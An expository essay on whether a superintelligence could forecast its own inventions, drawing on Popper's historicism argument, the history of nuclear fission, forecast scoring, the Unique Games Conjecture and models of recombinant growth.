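# Could a superintelligence forecast its own future inventions?

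## What would it mean to forecast one's own inventions?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including science and engineering. It would presumably invent things, some of which might be dangerous. How much could it know about its inventions before making them? Some people expect that it would foresee its discoveries and could avoid the harmful ones. Others hold that invention is unpredictable in principle, or nearly so, and that more intelligence does little to change that.

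The definition of superintelligence used here follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community, which achieve things no individual can, because they are not single intellects and do many things worse than one person does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by the US legislators Sanders and Casar, includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks. That definition is too broad for the present question, since a system that only matched people would probably foresee its inventions about as well as people foresee theirs. Even a system that met Bostrom's standard would be far from omniscient. Physics, economics and computational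 complexity (the number of steps a problem takes to solve) would still constrain it, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) points out in *ASI existential risk*.

AI systems already discover things. Google's AlphaChip, one of Nielsen's examples, takes hours to produce chip layouts that took engineers weeks or months. By late 2026, AI systems had also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades and found new results in cryptography.

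### Four kinds of forecast

In the US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the term "technology forecasting" covers predictions of an invention itself, its timing, its characteristics, its performance and its spread. Someone can know a good deal about one of these and nothing about another, so it helps to separate four kinds of forecast:

- A design forecast is an account of how a future invention will work, detailed enough to build from.
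- A feasibility forecast is a claim that someone can build a device with a given function, with no account of how.
- A timing forecast is a claim about when an invention will arrive, or how fast a technology will improve.
- An effects forecast is a claim about what an invention will do to the world once people use it.

Nuclear power shows how far apart the four can be. A well-informed physicist at the end of 1935 knew that atoms hold enormous amounts of energy. Physicists had known this for three decades, because radium gives off heat and radiation without any visible fuel. They could also calculate the amount. Four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than the one helium atom they could form, and Einstein's equation E = mc² converts the missing mass into energy. Nobody knew how to get the energy out. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) recounts that physicists could split a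 lithium nucleus by firing protons at it, and that each split released some 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles). But only about one proton in a hundred million split a nucleus. On those figures, a beam of million-volt protons used roughly six million times the energy it released.

The best-known forecast of the period rested on that arithmetic. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, said in 1933 that anyone who hoped to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine". Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that Einstein compared bombarding nuclei to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

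Frédéric Joliot-Curie defended the opposite view in December 1935, when he and Irène Joliot-Curie received a Nobel Prize for making new radioactive elements. At the end of their joint lecture, *Conférence Nobel* (Joliot-Curie, 1935), he predicted that researchers who could build and break elements at will would learn to produce explosive transmutations, "véritables réactions chimiques à chaînes" (true chemical chain reactions). If these spread through matter, he said, they would release usable energy on an enormous scale. His forecast that this was feasible was right, but his grounds were thin, since he appealed to the ever faster progress of science and offered no calculation. Rutherford had better numbers, but they applied to one method, firing charged particles at nuclei that repel them, and the eventual solution used another. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau came closer in 1934. He said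 that charged particles looked hopeless, but that "one is all set" if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons.

Nobody in 1935 had the design for a nuclear reactor. A reactor works because a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, which then releases two or three more neutrons that can split others. Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone had speculated about splitting heavy nuclei, although well-known data showed that such a split would release energy. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard came closest. He applied for a patent on a neutron chain reaction in 1934, but he expected it to run on beryllium, which does not work. In the last days of 1938, with another candidate element ruled out, he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw the patent. That same month, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found barium where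 they had expected radium, which was the first clear evidence that uranium splits. A month later, Szilard cabled the Admiralty to disregard his request.

Forecasts of timing were mostly vague or wrong. In 1922 the mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that atomic energy would inevitably come, perhaps soon and perhaps after a century. In 1924 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon. Joliot-Curie gave no date. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, almost seven years after the Nobel lecture. Being right about feasibility had not helped anyone predict the decade. Bostrom makes the same point about computing, where a study of what is physically possible shows at best what will happen if people want it, but not when it will happen.

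A person can foresee the effects of an invention without expecting it to be built. The astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote in 1935 that "unlimited energy means unlimited power for war and destruction", but he called practical atomic energy little more than a dream. Joliot-Curie feared that the reaction might spread to every element on the planet and make it flare up like a new star. That cannot happen, because only a few heavy nuclei sustain such a chain, but he could not have known this without knowing the design. Even knowing the design is not enough to predict the effects. In January 1939, when physicists had just learned of fission, Szilard told the banker Lewis Strauss that he expected atomic bombs and medical isotopes but doubted that nuclear power would pay. In the 1950s, when working reactors already existed, Strauss wrongly predicted electricity too cheap to meter.

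### What makes a forecast good

"Will learn to" and "moonshine" are hard to score because neither comes with a number. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, in If Anyone Builds It's online companion to a book on AI risk, includes an anecdote that shows how a number helps. When the physicist Isidor Rabi told Fermi about Szilard's idea of a chain reaction, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said that it was a remote possibility. When Rabi pressed him again, Fermi put it at 10 percent, which Rabi did not consider remote. Without that number, the two men could have agreed on "remote possibility" and made quite different plans.

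Once a forecast has a probability, anyone can score it against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Fermi gave 10 percent to something that proved possible, so he scores 0.81. Admiral William Leahy, whom Nielsen quotes, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would "never go off". If we read that as a probability of zero, he scores 1, the worst possible score.

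A single outcome is little evidence of whether a forecast was good, since events with a 10 percent chance happen about one time in ten. Over many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events occur. If a system gives each of a hundred research projects a 70 percent chance of success and about seventy succeed, it is well calibrated at that level.

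A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which inventions are more likely to work. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposed devices will work, and that a forecaster who knows only this overall rate gives every device a 20 percent chance. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.16, but they don't help anyone choose among the devices. A second forecaster gives 80 percent to 20 devices, of which 16 work, and 5 percent to the other 80, of which 4 work. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.07, because the probabilities help separate the devices that work from those that don't. Forecasts should therefore be compared with a simple baseline, such as the overall success rate, the continuation of a past trend, or the assumption that nothing will change.

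Always predicting that a rare invention won't arrive can be a very accurate strategy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy warned that the earth was a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator. Someone who predicted every New Year's Day from that year on that nobody would achieve a controlled nuclear chain reaction in the next twelve months would have been right 39 times in a row before being wrong in 1942. Few physicists could have been more accurate, but the predictions would have been useless to anyone who needed warning. For rare inventions, a better test is how much a forecaster raised the probability beforehand, and whether they raised it just as much for inventions that never came.

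The National Research Council considered a forecast successful if the decisions people based on it turned out better than they would have without it. By that standard, even a rough forecast can be useful. A system choosing between two lines of research would not need to know the design of what each would produce if it could tell that one was ten times more likely to yield a weapon.

### Who forecasts whom

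The difficulty also depends on who is forecasting. An outsider, such as a safety team at an AI company, could study a superintelligence's past work and perhaps its code, but is by definition less capable than the system it is trying to predict. A superintelligence predicting what it will invent with its current abilities would not have that disadvantage, and it could draw on its plans and unfinished work, though forecasting would use computing time it could otherwise spend on inventing. If it tried to predict what a more capable later version of itself will invent, its position would be much like the outsider's.

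That last case arises because a superintelligence might improve itself. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1966 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people in all such activities could design better machines still. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) quotes Good's argument but doubts that the improvement would be fast, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and chips kept improving only because companies added more labour and money. If Thorstad is right, a system's immediate successors would resemble it closely, and predicting them would be little harder than predicting itself, but if Good is right, they could quickly become very different from it.

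The physicists of the 1930s give a rough human parallel. Joliot-Curie said in his lecture that two new installations in France had raised the output of artificial radioactive elements a hundredfold, and that output would soon rise far higher. He was forecasting only a short step ahead, using equipment he understood. In January 1936, Niels Bohr tried something harder, which was to judge where the growth of knowledge was leading. He said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of atomic energy seemed to become. Three years later, when a younger colleague, Otto Frisch, explained fission to him, Bohr struck his forehead and exclaimed, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Bohr was no cleverer than he had been in 1936, but he now had one more experimental result. A later version of a superintelligence might have many more results and also be cleverer.

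### The case on each side

Those who doubt that a superintelligence could forecast its inventions make four main arguments. First, the philosopher Karl Popper held that anyone who could predict a future discovery in full would already have made it. Second, new ideas arise from combining existing ones and can then be combined themselves, so the possibilities may multiply faster than any mind can survey them. Third, prediction requires data, precise measurement and computing time as well as intelligence, and there may be no shortcut to learning the outcome of some processes early. Fourth, a predictor may be unable to compute its own future results before it produces them, and no one can say exactly what a more intelligent successor will do.

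Those who think a superintelligence could forecast a great deal argue that most useful forecasts do not require a design, because physical law limits what any device can do, past trends indicate how fast a technology improves, and it is often clear what an invention should do long before anyone knows how to make it. They add that a system could inspect its own plans and code and decide which inventions to pursue, giving it knowledge of its future that no outside observer has.

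## Is predicting an invention the same as making it?

Karl Popper made the best-known case against predicting discoveries as part of an argument about politics. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he attacked what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws and that a social scientist who finds them can say what must come next. One of his targets was Marxism, which forecast that capitalism would collapse and socialism would replace it. According to the blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper had his main arguments by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In the 1957 preface he went further and claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons".

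### Popper's five steps

The refutation fits in a short list:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that forecasts history as physics forecasts the motion of planets.
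5. So historicism fails, because its basic aim was to make such forecasts.

Hardly anyone disputes that knowledge shapes history. Popper thought even people who see ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) uses Thomas Malthus to show how the first two steps lead to the third. Malthus knew the farming methods of his day, saw how fast populations were growing, and concluded that mass starvation was coming. It didn't come, because people later learned to grow more food and to limit births, and Malthus had no way of knowing what they would learn.

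The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper's reason was that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a proof. He said he also had a formal proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results. So he meant his conclusion to cover machines too, and none of the five steps depends on how clever the predictor is. A superintelligence would know far more today than any person does, but it still would not know today what it will first learn tomorrow.

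Popper applied his argument to historical developments only so far as new knowledge might influence them. He thought economists could still test their theories by predicting that certain developments would follow under certain conditions. This limit exempts much everyday forecasting, but an invention is new knowledge almost by definition, so the argument applies to it.

### The wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in *After Virtue* (1981), and credited the example to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains that it will have a rim, spokes, a hub and perhaps an axle, then realizes to his dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it by describing it.

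MacIntyre concluded that predicting an invention means saying what it is, which amounts to inventing it. He restricted this claim to inventions that need a radically new concept. Once people have carts, someone can predict a bigger cart without inventing anything.

The story is persuasive partly because its example is a wheel, which is so simple that anyone who can describe one can more or less make one. If the Stone Age speaker had instead predicted a heap of special rocks that would give off heat without burning, he would have fairly described an early nuclear reactor but been no closer to building one.

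### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch took up the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which separates prediction from prophecy. Times Higher Education's review of the book describes prediction as resting rationally on present knowledge, and prophecy as resting on an inability to imagine future knowledge. Forecasting that little new knowledge will come is also prophecy in this sense. Zender's *The Unknowable Future* gives the example of the physicist Albert Michelson, who announced in 1894 that the important fundamental laws of physics had all been discovered. Relativity and quantum mechanics followed within a few decades.

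Deutsch uses the example of nuclear power in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview by the podcaster Joe Walker. He says that someone forecasting the future of energy in 1900 would have left nuclear power out, because physicists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply energy. Predicting nuclear power then would have been the same as already having the discovery, which is a contradiction.

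He is right that nobody in 1900 could have described a reactor. But Soddy gave his warning about a storehouse of explosives in 1903, before anyone had heard of a neutron or of fission. In 1934 Landau named the kind of reaction that would be needed, again without knowing of an example. Both men predicted something about nuclear power without inventing it, so the contradiction must apply to something narrower than "predicting nuclear power".

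Deutsch also makes a stronger claim. Zender quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict even the probability of an outcome when new knowledge will affect it. On that view, Fermi could not have justified giving a chain reaction a 10 percent chance. Popper's argument rules out knowing tomorrow's discovery today, which would be a contradiction, but it does not rule out assigning that discovery a probability.

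In the interview, Walker raises a better reason to doubt such numbers. The statistician Leonard Savage distinguished small worlds, where a person can think through every possibility in advance, from large ones, where they cannot. He held that the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, which gives each possibility a probability, makes sense only in small worlds. Invention looks like a large world, since nobody can list the ideas that people have not yet had. Still, a forecaster who cannot list every possible method can ask a question with only two answers, such as whether anyone will achieve a chain reaction by 1945. It is still difficult to find a probability with any basis, but forecasters can test theirs by checking their calibration over many such questions.

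### True by definition?

Popper wrote that we cannot "anticipate" today what we will know only tomorrow. McDonough quotes the line with "know" instead of "anticipate", which makes the claim obviously true, because anything we already know is not something we will know only tomorrow. Popper's claim is stronger, since people often anticipate things they do not know. His argument needs that stronger claim to rule out forecasting, but the stronger claim is not obviously true.

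Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* makes this objection with an analogy to an exam. A professor tells his class that they won't know the answers to some of the questions, because it is impossible to know an answer you don't know. This is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any questions whose answers the students don't know. Likewise, if future knowledge means what we do not yet know, then we know none of it, but that does not rule out saying something about what people will come to accept.

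A little notation makes the gap easier to see. Let $K_0$ be everything a forecaster knows today and $K_1$ everything it will know in a year. Its new knowledge is

$$N = K_1 \setminus K_0$$

that is, whatever is in $K_1$ and not in $K_0$. By definition, $N$ and $K_0$ have no members in common. But $K_0$ may still contain true statements about $N$, such as "$N$ will include a way to store electricity at half of today's cost". In logical terms, let $W(x)$ mean that design $x$ works. Knowing $W(d)$ for some particular design $d$ is very different from knowing

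$$\exists x\, W(x)$$

which says only that some working design exists. Someone can have good grounds for the existence claim without being able to name a single example. Popper's reasoning stops a forecaster from already having next year's $W(d)$. It does not touch the existence claim.

The definition also leaves open how large $N$ will be. The Mises Wire article grants that the past is full of discoveries no one anticipated, and that the future probably will be too. That expectation is sensible, but it rests on experience, not logic. It also fits poorly with Popper's own philosophy, because he rejected induction, the practice of inferring what will happen from what has happened before.

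Philosophers have argued over these points for decades. Peter Urbach published *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* in 1978. In 2004, Eerik Lagerspetz defended the growth-of-knowledge argument against some of its critics, but held that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. That seems right, because to reach a conclusion about the future, Popper has to assume that knowledge will keep growing and shaping events, which is a general claim about where history is heading.

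### What the argument rules out

The argument holds up well for design forecasts, because anyone who could make one would already have the design. This is true even if the forecaster doesn't understand the words it predicts. If a machine could predict, letter by letter, a paper that chemists will write next year, it could print the paper today, and the first chemist to read it would have the discovery a year early.

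However, the contradiction arises only when the forecaster and the discoverer share the same knowledge. Suppose a superintelligence works out the structure of a drug that a university team will find in three years. It has predicted the team's invention in full without contradiction, because it already knows the drug and the team does not. One person can rarely predict another's invention this way, since it would take nearly everything the other person knows and more. A superintelligence might often do it for people's inventions but could not do it for its own, because a drug it has already worked out is no longer one of its future discoveries.

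Having a design is also different from knowing that it works. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, holds that a claim adds to scientific knowledge only if it withstands tests of its predictions. Szilard's 1934 design for a chain reaction used the wrong element. If he had guessed uranium, much of the design would have been right, but he would still have needed experiments to know that. Similarly, a forecaster that lists twenty candidate designs and says that one will probably succeed has already done the inventing, but it does not yet know which, if any, will work.

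If a superintelligence forecast a new weapon in full detail, it would have invented the weapon in MacIntyre's sense, but no weapon would exist, and the system could still decide against building one. Having to invent something in order to foresee it is therefore a fairly mild restriction when the invention is a machine that is hard to build. The restriction is much more serious when most of the danger is in the design, as with a recipe that anyone could follow.

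MacIntyre's point mostly doesn't apply to feasibility forecasts. As the Mises Wire article mentions, some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. They only had to name its function, which was to show moving pictures from far away. But the point does apply when the function itself needs a new concept. In 1850 nobody could have predicted an instrument for counting alpha particles, because nobody had the idea of an alpha particle. Rutherford named alpha rays in 1899, and in 1908 he and Hans Geiger built a counter. In the years between, a physicist could have said what such an instrument should do without knowing how to make one. How far ahead a feasibility forecast can reach therefore depends on which concepts the forecaster already has. A superintelligence would presumably have more concepts than people do, and could name functions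 that mean nothing to us, but its concepts would still be limited at any given moment.

Predicting when an advance will come takes even less knowledge of its content. An engineer in 1980 could expect chips to hold many more transistors by 1990 without knowing how anyone would fit them in. Popper's different objection to this sort of reasoning was that a trend, unlike a law, describes what happened at a certain time and place and lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. For chips, those conditions included ideas nobody had had yet and, according to Thorstad's figures, a steep increase in research effort. The engineer's forecast was risky because it relied on discoveries he could not name, but it was still coherent.

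### Effects and other people's ideas

Even a forecaster who knows an invention perfectly well may fail to predict its effects, because they depend on what other people go on to think of. Deutsch continues his nuclear example by imagining that someone in 1900 had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming. That person might have concluded that the world would burn much less fossil fuel after about 1950, and so would be spared global warming. They could not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear energy.

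Publishing a forecast can add to the problem. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would fail and change their practices to prevent the revolution. Deutsch thinks we cannot even tell in advance which parts of the future will be affected by new knowledge. Astronomers can predict the orbit of Mars only by assuming that nobody will interfere with it. If Deutsch is right, it is hard to know where Popper's limit applies. In practice, it is often clear enough. People currently have no means of moving Mars, so a forecaster who ignores that possibility for the next ten years takes very little risk.

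People's reactions may still be predictable in principle. Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects three arguments that social systems are unpredictable in principle. None is Popper's, but they show how such claims tend to fail. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann held that an organisation's response to something like a tax reform depends on internal structures created by its own past decisions, which outsiders can never know in enough detail. Lohse answers that sociologists don't need that detail, because they can use stable patterns in how organisations behave to say roughly which outcomes are likely. He also finds no uncontroversial case of a social system that is chaotic in the mathematical sense, where tiny differences at the start lead to very different results.

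His remaining case comes from chemistry. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1925 that chemists could learn a new compound's properties only by experiment, however much they knew about its elements. This was a reasonable reading of the chemistry of the time. But within two years physicists had begun to apply quantum theory to chemical bonds, and it turned out that the properties had seemed impossible to deduce in principle because chemists lacked the right theory. Lohse accepts that the same could happen to similar claims about society. The evidence therefore favours rough forecasts of an invention's effects over detailed ones, and gives little support to the idea that no prediction is possible.

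### A conjecture that waited 24 years

Mathematics is an unusually clear test because mathematicians often state a result long before anyone can prove it. The Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is one example.

A unique game is a colouring puzzle on a network. The player gives each node one of $k$ colours. Every link has a rule that, for each colour at one end, allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one node forces the colours of its neighbours, and so on through the network. The puzzle gets hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. Let $\mathrm{val}(G)$ be the largest fraction of rules that any colouring of a network $G$ can obey. Khot conjectured that for all positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, however small, there is a number of colours $k$ that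 makes it NP-hard to tell apart networks with

$$\mathrm{val}(G) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and networks with}\quad \mathrm{val}(G) \le \delta$$

An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can reliably distinguish an almost perfectly solvable puzzle from an almost hopeless one unless every problem in that family also has a fast method.

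Khot and other researchers soon worked out what would follow if his conjecture was true. In the max-cut problem, the aim is to split a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A fast algorithm from the mid-1990s always gets at least 87.8 percent of the best possible result. Khot and several colleagues showed that, if the conjecture held, guaranteeing a higher percentage would be NP-hard. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this kind of result to a whole class of problems. By then specialists had proved a series of if-then theorems that amounted to a detailed forecast of the effects of a discovery nobody had made.

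Researchers still disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. In 2010 three researchers found an algorithm for unique games that was faster than many people expected for an NP-hard problem, which was evidence against the conjecture. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed the proof of a weaker, related conjecture. A specialist could reasonably have thought the original conjecture less likely after the first result and more likely after the second, without ever having a proof of it.

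The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof's construction was completely new. People had known the conjecture's exact statement for 24 years, and many of its consequences for most of that time, but the method surprised even a specialist.

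This divides Popper's "what we shall know only tomorrow" into two parts, the result and the construction used to prove it. Khot wrote down in 2002 exactly what mathematicians would come to know in 2026, but he had no proof. This fits Popper's own view that scientific theories are always conjectures. In 2025, however, nobody could have fully described the construction without already having it, so Popper's argument applies to that part without exception.

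MacIntyre could fairly add that the conjecture was itself an invention, so the unpredictable step had come earlier. The conjecture builds on results from the early 1990s about checking proofs by reading only a few of their symbols, and a mathematician in 1980 would have lacked the concepts to state it.

A precise conjecture can also be wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler guessed that at least five fifth powers are needed to add up to another fifth power, and nobody could refute him for almost two centuries. In 1966 a computer search found four that do it:

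$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Euler had stated a conjecture as exactly as Khot did, and it was false. Naming a future discovery is much easier than making it, but naming it doesn't ensure that it will come. Most inventors also have vaguer targets than mathematicians do. Mathematicians know what would count as a proof of Khot's conjecture, but it is much less clear what would count as a machine that understands people.

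### Forecasts about AI

Some of Deutsch's followers now use Popper's argument against forecasts about AI, including *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superintelligent. They say that such progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, and that anyone who could predict those ideas would already have them. They conclude that the scenario is prophecy, no matter how many trend lines support it.

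Applied that broadly, the argument would also rule out the forecasts its proponents prefer. One critic of *AI 2027* calls such forecasting impossible in principle, but then makes two forecasts that also concern the future growth of knowledge: that AI will not cause long-term unemployment, and that AI systems will not become creative without a breakthrough in understanding minds.

Popperians disagree about how far the argument goes. Brett Hall, who popularises Deutsch's work, wrote that "all predictions involving people" are prophecies. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replies that people predict one another all the time, and that Popper ruled out only predictions about the course of history. His example is a tenant who expects the landlord to be upset if the rent stops coming. If every prediction about people had to be wrong, this prediction and its opposite would both be wrong,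 which is impossible. So some predictions about people must come true. The argument doesn't show whether anyone can tell beforehand which ones will, and Masrani agrees that we find out only by checking.

He advises making forecasts conditional and saying when they apply. He contrasts two forecasts by the Argentine president Javier Milei, an economist. In one, Milei wrote that lifting Argentina's currency controls without a surge in demand for money would push inflation to about 150 percent in a good case and 450 percent in a bad one. Anyone can check that forecast if the conditions are met. In the other, Milei expected a technological singularity at some unspecified time, so he can never be proved wrong. *AI 2027* gives dates, so it is testable by this standard, however likely it is to be right. A superintelligence could do the same for its own research, for instance by forecasting what it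 will achieve if it spends a year and a given amount of computing power on a problem.

The usual reply to the Popperian objection comes from chess. An amateur who sits down against Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, can be almost sure of losing without being able to say which moves will do it. Chess ratings even put a number on this. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score, with a draw counting as half a point, is

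$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. Against a strong amateur with a rating of 2000, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of 0.993 points per game. The forecast contains no chess moves, and the amateur could not use it to play better. It is also compatible with Vinge's principle, which rules out only exact predictions of what a more intelligent agent will do.

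Defenders of the argument answer that playing chess does not create knowledge in the relevant sense, and that small advances in a narrow area are predictable anyway. A successful novelist is a better example for the reply. Readers can expect the novelist's next book to sell well and get good reviews, even though none of them could write it and its plot does not exist yet. Similarly, someone in 2025 who saw how quickly AI systems were improving at mathematics might have expected them to prove a famous conjecture soon, without having any idea of the proof.

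These forecasts work because the forecaster knows the goal, whether that is checkmate, a popular novel or a proof, and how often the player, novelist or system has reached similar goals. Kasparov's rating summarises thousands of results in a game whose rules do not change. A first-time novelist has no such record, so readers have little basis for predicting the reviews. If a superintelligence had set out to make a cheaper battery and had usually succeeded at similar tasks, an observer could reasonably expect a cheaper battery without knowing any of the chemistry. An observer who knew only that the system was very intelligent would have no reason to expect a battery rather than anything else.

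## Does the growing number of possible ideas defeat forecasting?

A second argument against forecasting depends on the number of possible inventions, whereas Popper's applies even if only one invention is left to make. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, gives the example of Gutenberg's printing press, which combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press. Each new combination can become part of others, so the number of possible inventions grows as people invent.

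### Weitzman's model

Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) bases a theory of economic growth on this idea. Weitzman compares inventors to plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get new ones and can then cross the offspring. Combining ideas this way is called recombination.

Suppose that inventors start with 100 ideas, try every pair once, and find that 1 percent of the pairs, rounded down, produce a useful new idea. The 100 ideas make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, so the first round adds 49 ideas, for a total of 149. Those 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are new. The inventors try the new pairs in the next round, and the process repeats.

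| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

For the first few rounds, the growth looks unremarkable. By the fifth, each round produces more ideas than all the earlier rounds together.

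Anyone who knows the 1 percent rate can forecast every number in the table, but forecasting which ideas will turn out useful is much harder. There are about 10¹¹⁸ ways to choose 49 successes from 4,950 pairs. A forecaster could easily list all the pairs for the first round, but to list the pairs for the second, they would need to know which first-round pairs succeeded.

Weitzman concluded that people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth. If each test in the example cost a million dollars, the sixth round would cost about $1.6 trillion and the seventh $153 trillion, more than seven times what the US economy produced in 2020. From then on, inventors would have far more ideas than they could test, and the pace of invention would depend on their budget. That would make the pace easier to forecast, but what they invented would depend heavily on which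 few ideas they chose to try.

### Combinations of any size

Inventors can also join more than two things at once. With $n$ components, each one is either in a combination or out of it, so there are $2^n$ possible combinations. For 400 components, a number the example passes in its fourth round, that gives

$$2^{400} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{120}$$

This is roughly the number of operations that the whole observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, derived that figure from a theorem of quantum mechanics, which says that a system's energy limits how many elementary operations it can perform per second. The energy of the universe's matter is about its density $\rho$ times the square of the speed of light $c$, times a volume of about $(ct)^3$, where $t$ is the universe's age. Dividing by Planck's constant $\hbar$ gives the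 maximum rate, and multiplying by the age gives the total:

$$\frac{\rho c^2 \times (ct)^3}{\hbar} \times t = \frac{\rho c^5 t^4}{\hbar} \approx 10^{120}$$

A computer made of all the matter in the observable universe would by now have had barely enough time to list the combinations of 400 components, and none left to judge whether any of them worked. Waiting would not help much, because *Universal Limits on Computation* estimates that any observer in an accelerating universe has a comparable amount of computation available in the future.

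Faster computers help very little with this kind of growth. Every added component doubles the number of combinations, so a machine a million times faster could list the combinations of only twenty more components. If a superintelligence could forecast only by listing, its advantage over people would be small.

However, most of those 10¹²⁰ combinations contain around 200 components, and inventors rarely join 200 things in one step. If they join at most four at a time, 400 components give only about a billion combinations, which an ordinary computer can list in minutes. Some inventions do have thousands of parts. The largest machines for making computer chips combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers, according to *Recipes and Economic Growth*. But engineers build such machines from parts that already work, such as mirrors and robotic arms. Lloyd's number therefore rules out listing everything that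 400 components could form, but not listing the likely next steps.

### Can anyone list what is one step away?

The biologist Stuart Kauffman called the set of possible next steps the adjacent possible. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2013) describes it as everything people could reach in one step by modifying or recombining existing things. Video sharing was outside the adjacent possible when internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second, and faster connections brought it within reach. The idea helps forecasters somewhat, because they can rule out inventions whose parts do not exist yet. But the set changes with every step someone takes, so a list of what it contains soon goes out of date.

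Kauffman also makes the stronger claim that nobody could write the list even for a single step. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, argue for this using the example of a screwdriver. It can turn screws, open paint cans, wedge a door, scrape putty or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. They say the total number of uses is "indefinite", meaning neither a specific number such as 17 nor infinity.

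Kauffman and Roli give two reasons why nobody can list all the possible uses of an object. One use does not imply another, so someone who has seen an engine block serve as a paperweight cannot deduce that its corners would crack coconuts. New uses also depend on things that do not exist yet. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit an electrical connection. Without a list of possible uses, they argue, there is no set of outcomes to assign probabilities to, and so "we do not even know what can happen". They mostly discuss biological evolution but extend the claim to technology. *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, which Kauffman co-wrote, makes the same claim about new products. If this is right, more computing power would not help a superintelligence forecast its own inventions.

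The coconut example is weaker than it looks. "This block makes a good paperweight" does not imply "this block cracks coconuts", but someone who knows the block's weight and hardness, and how hard a coconut shell is, can work out that the block will crack one without having seen it done. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this kind of reasoning, and current AI systems already do some of it. The instructions in *CreativityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find new uses for tools, call for six uses of each part of an object, one ordinary and five for emergencies, along with the conditions under which each would fail.

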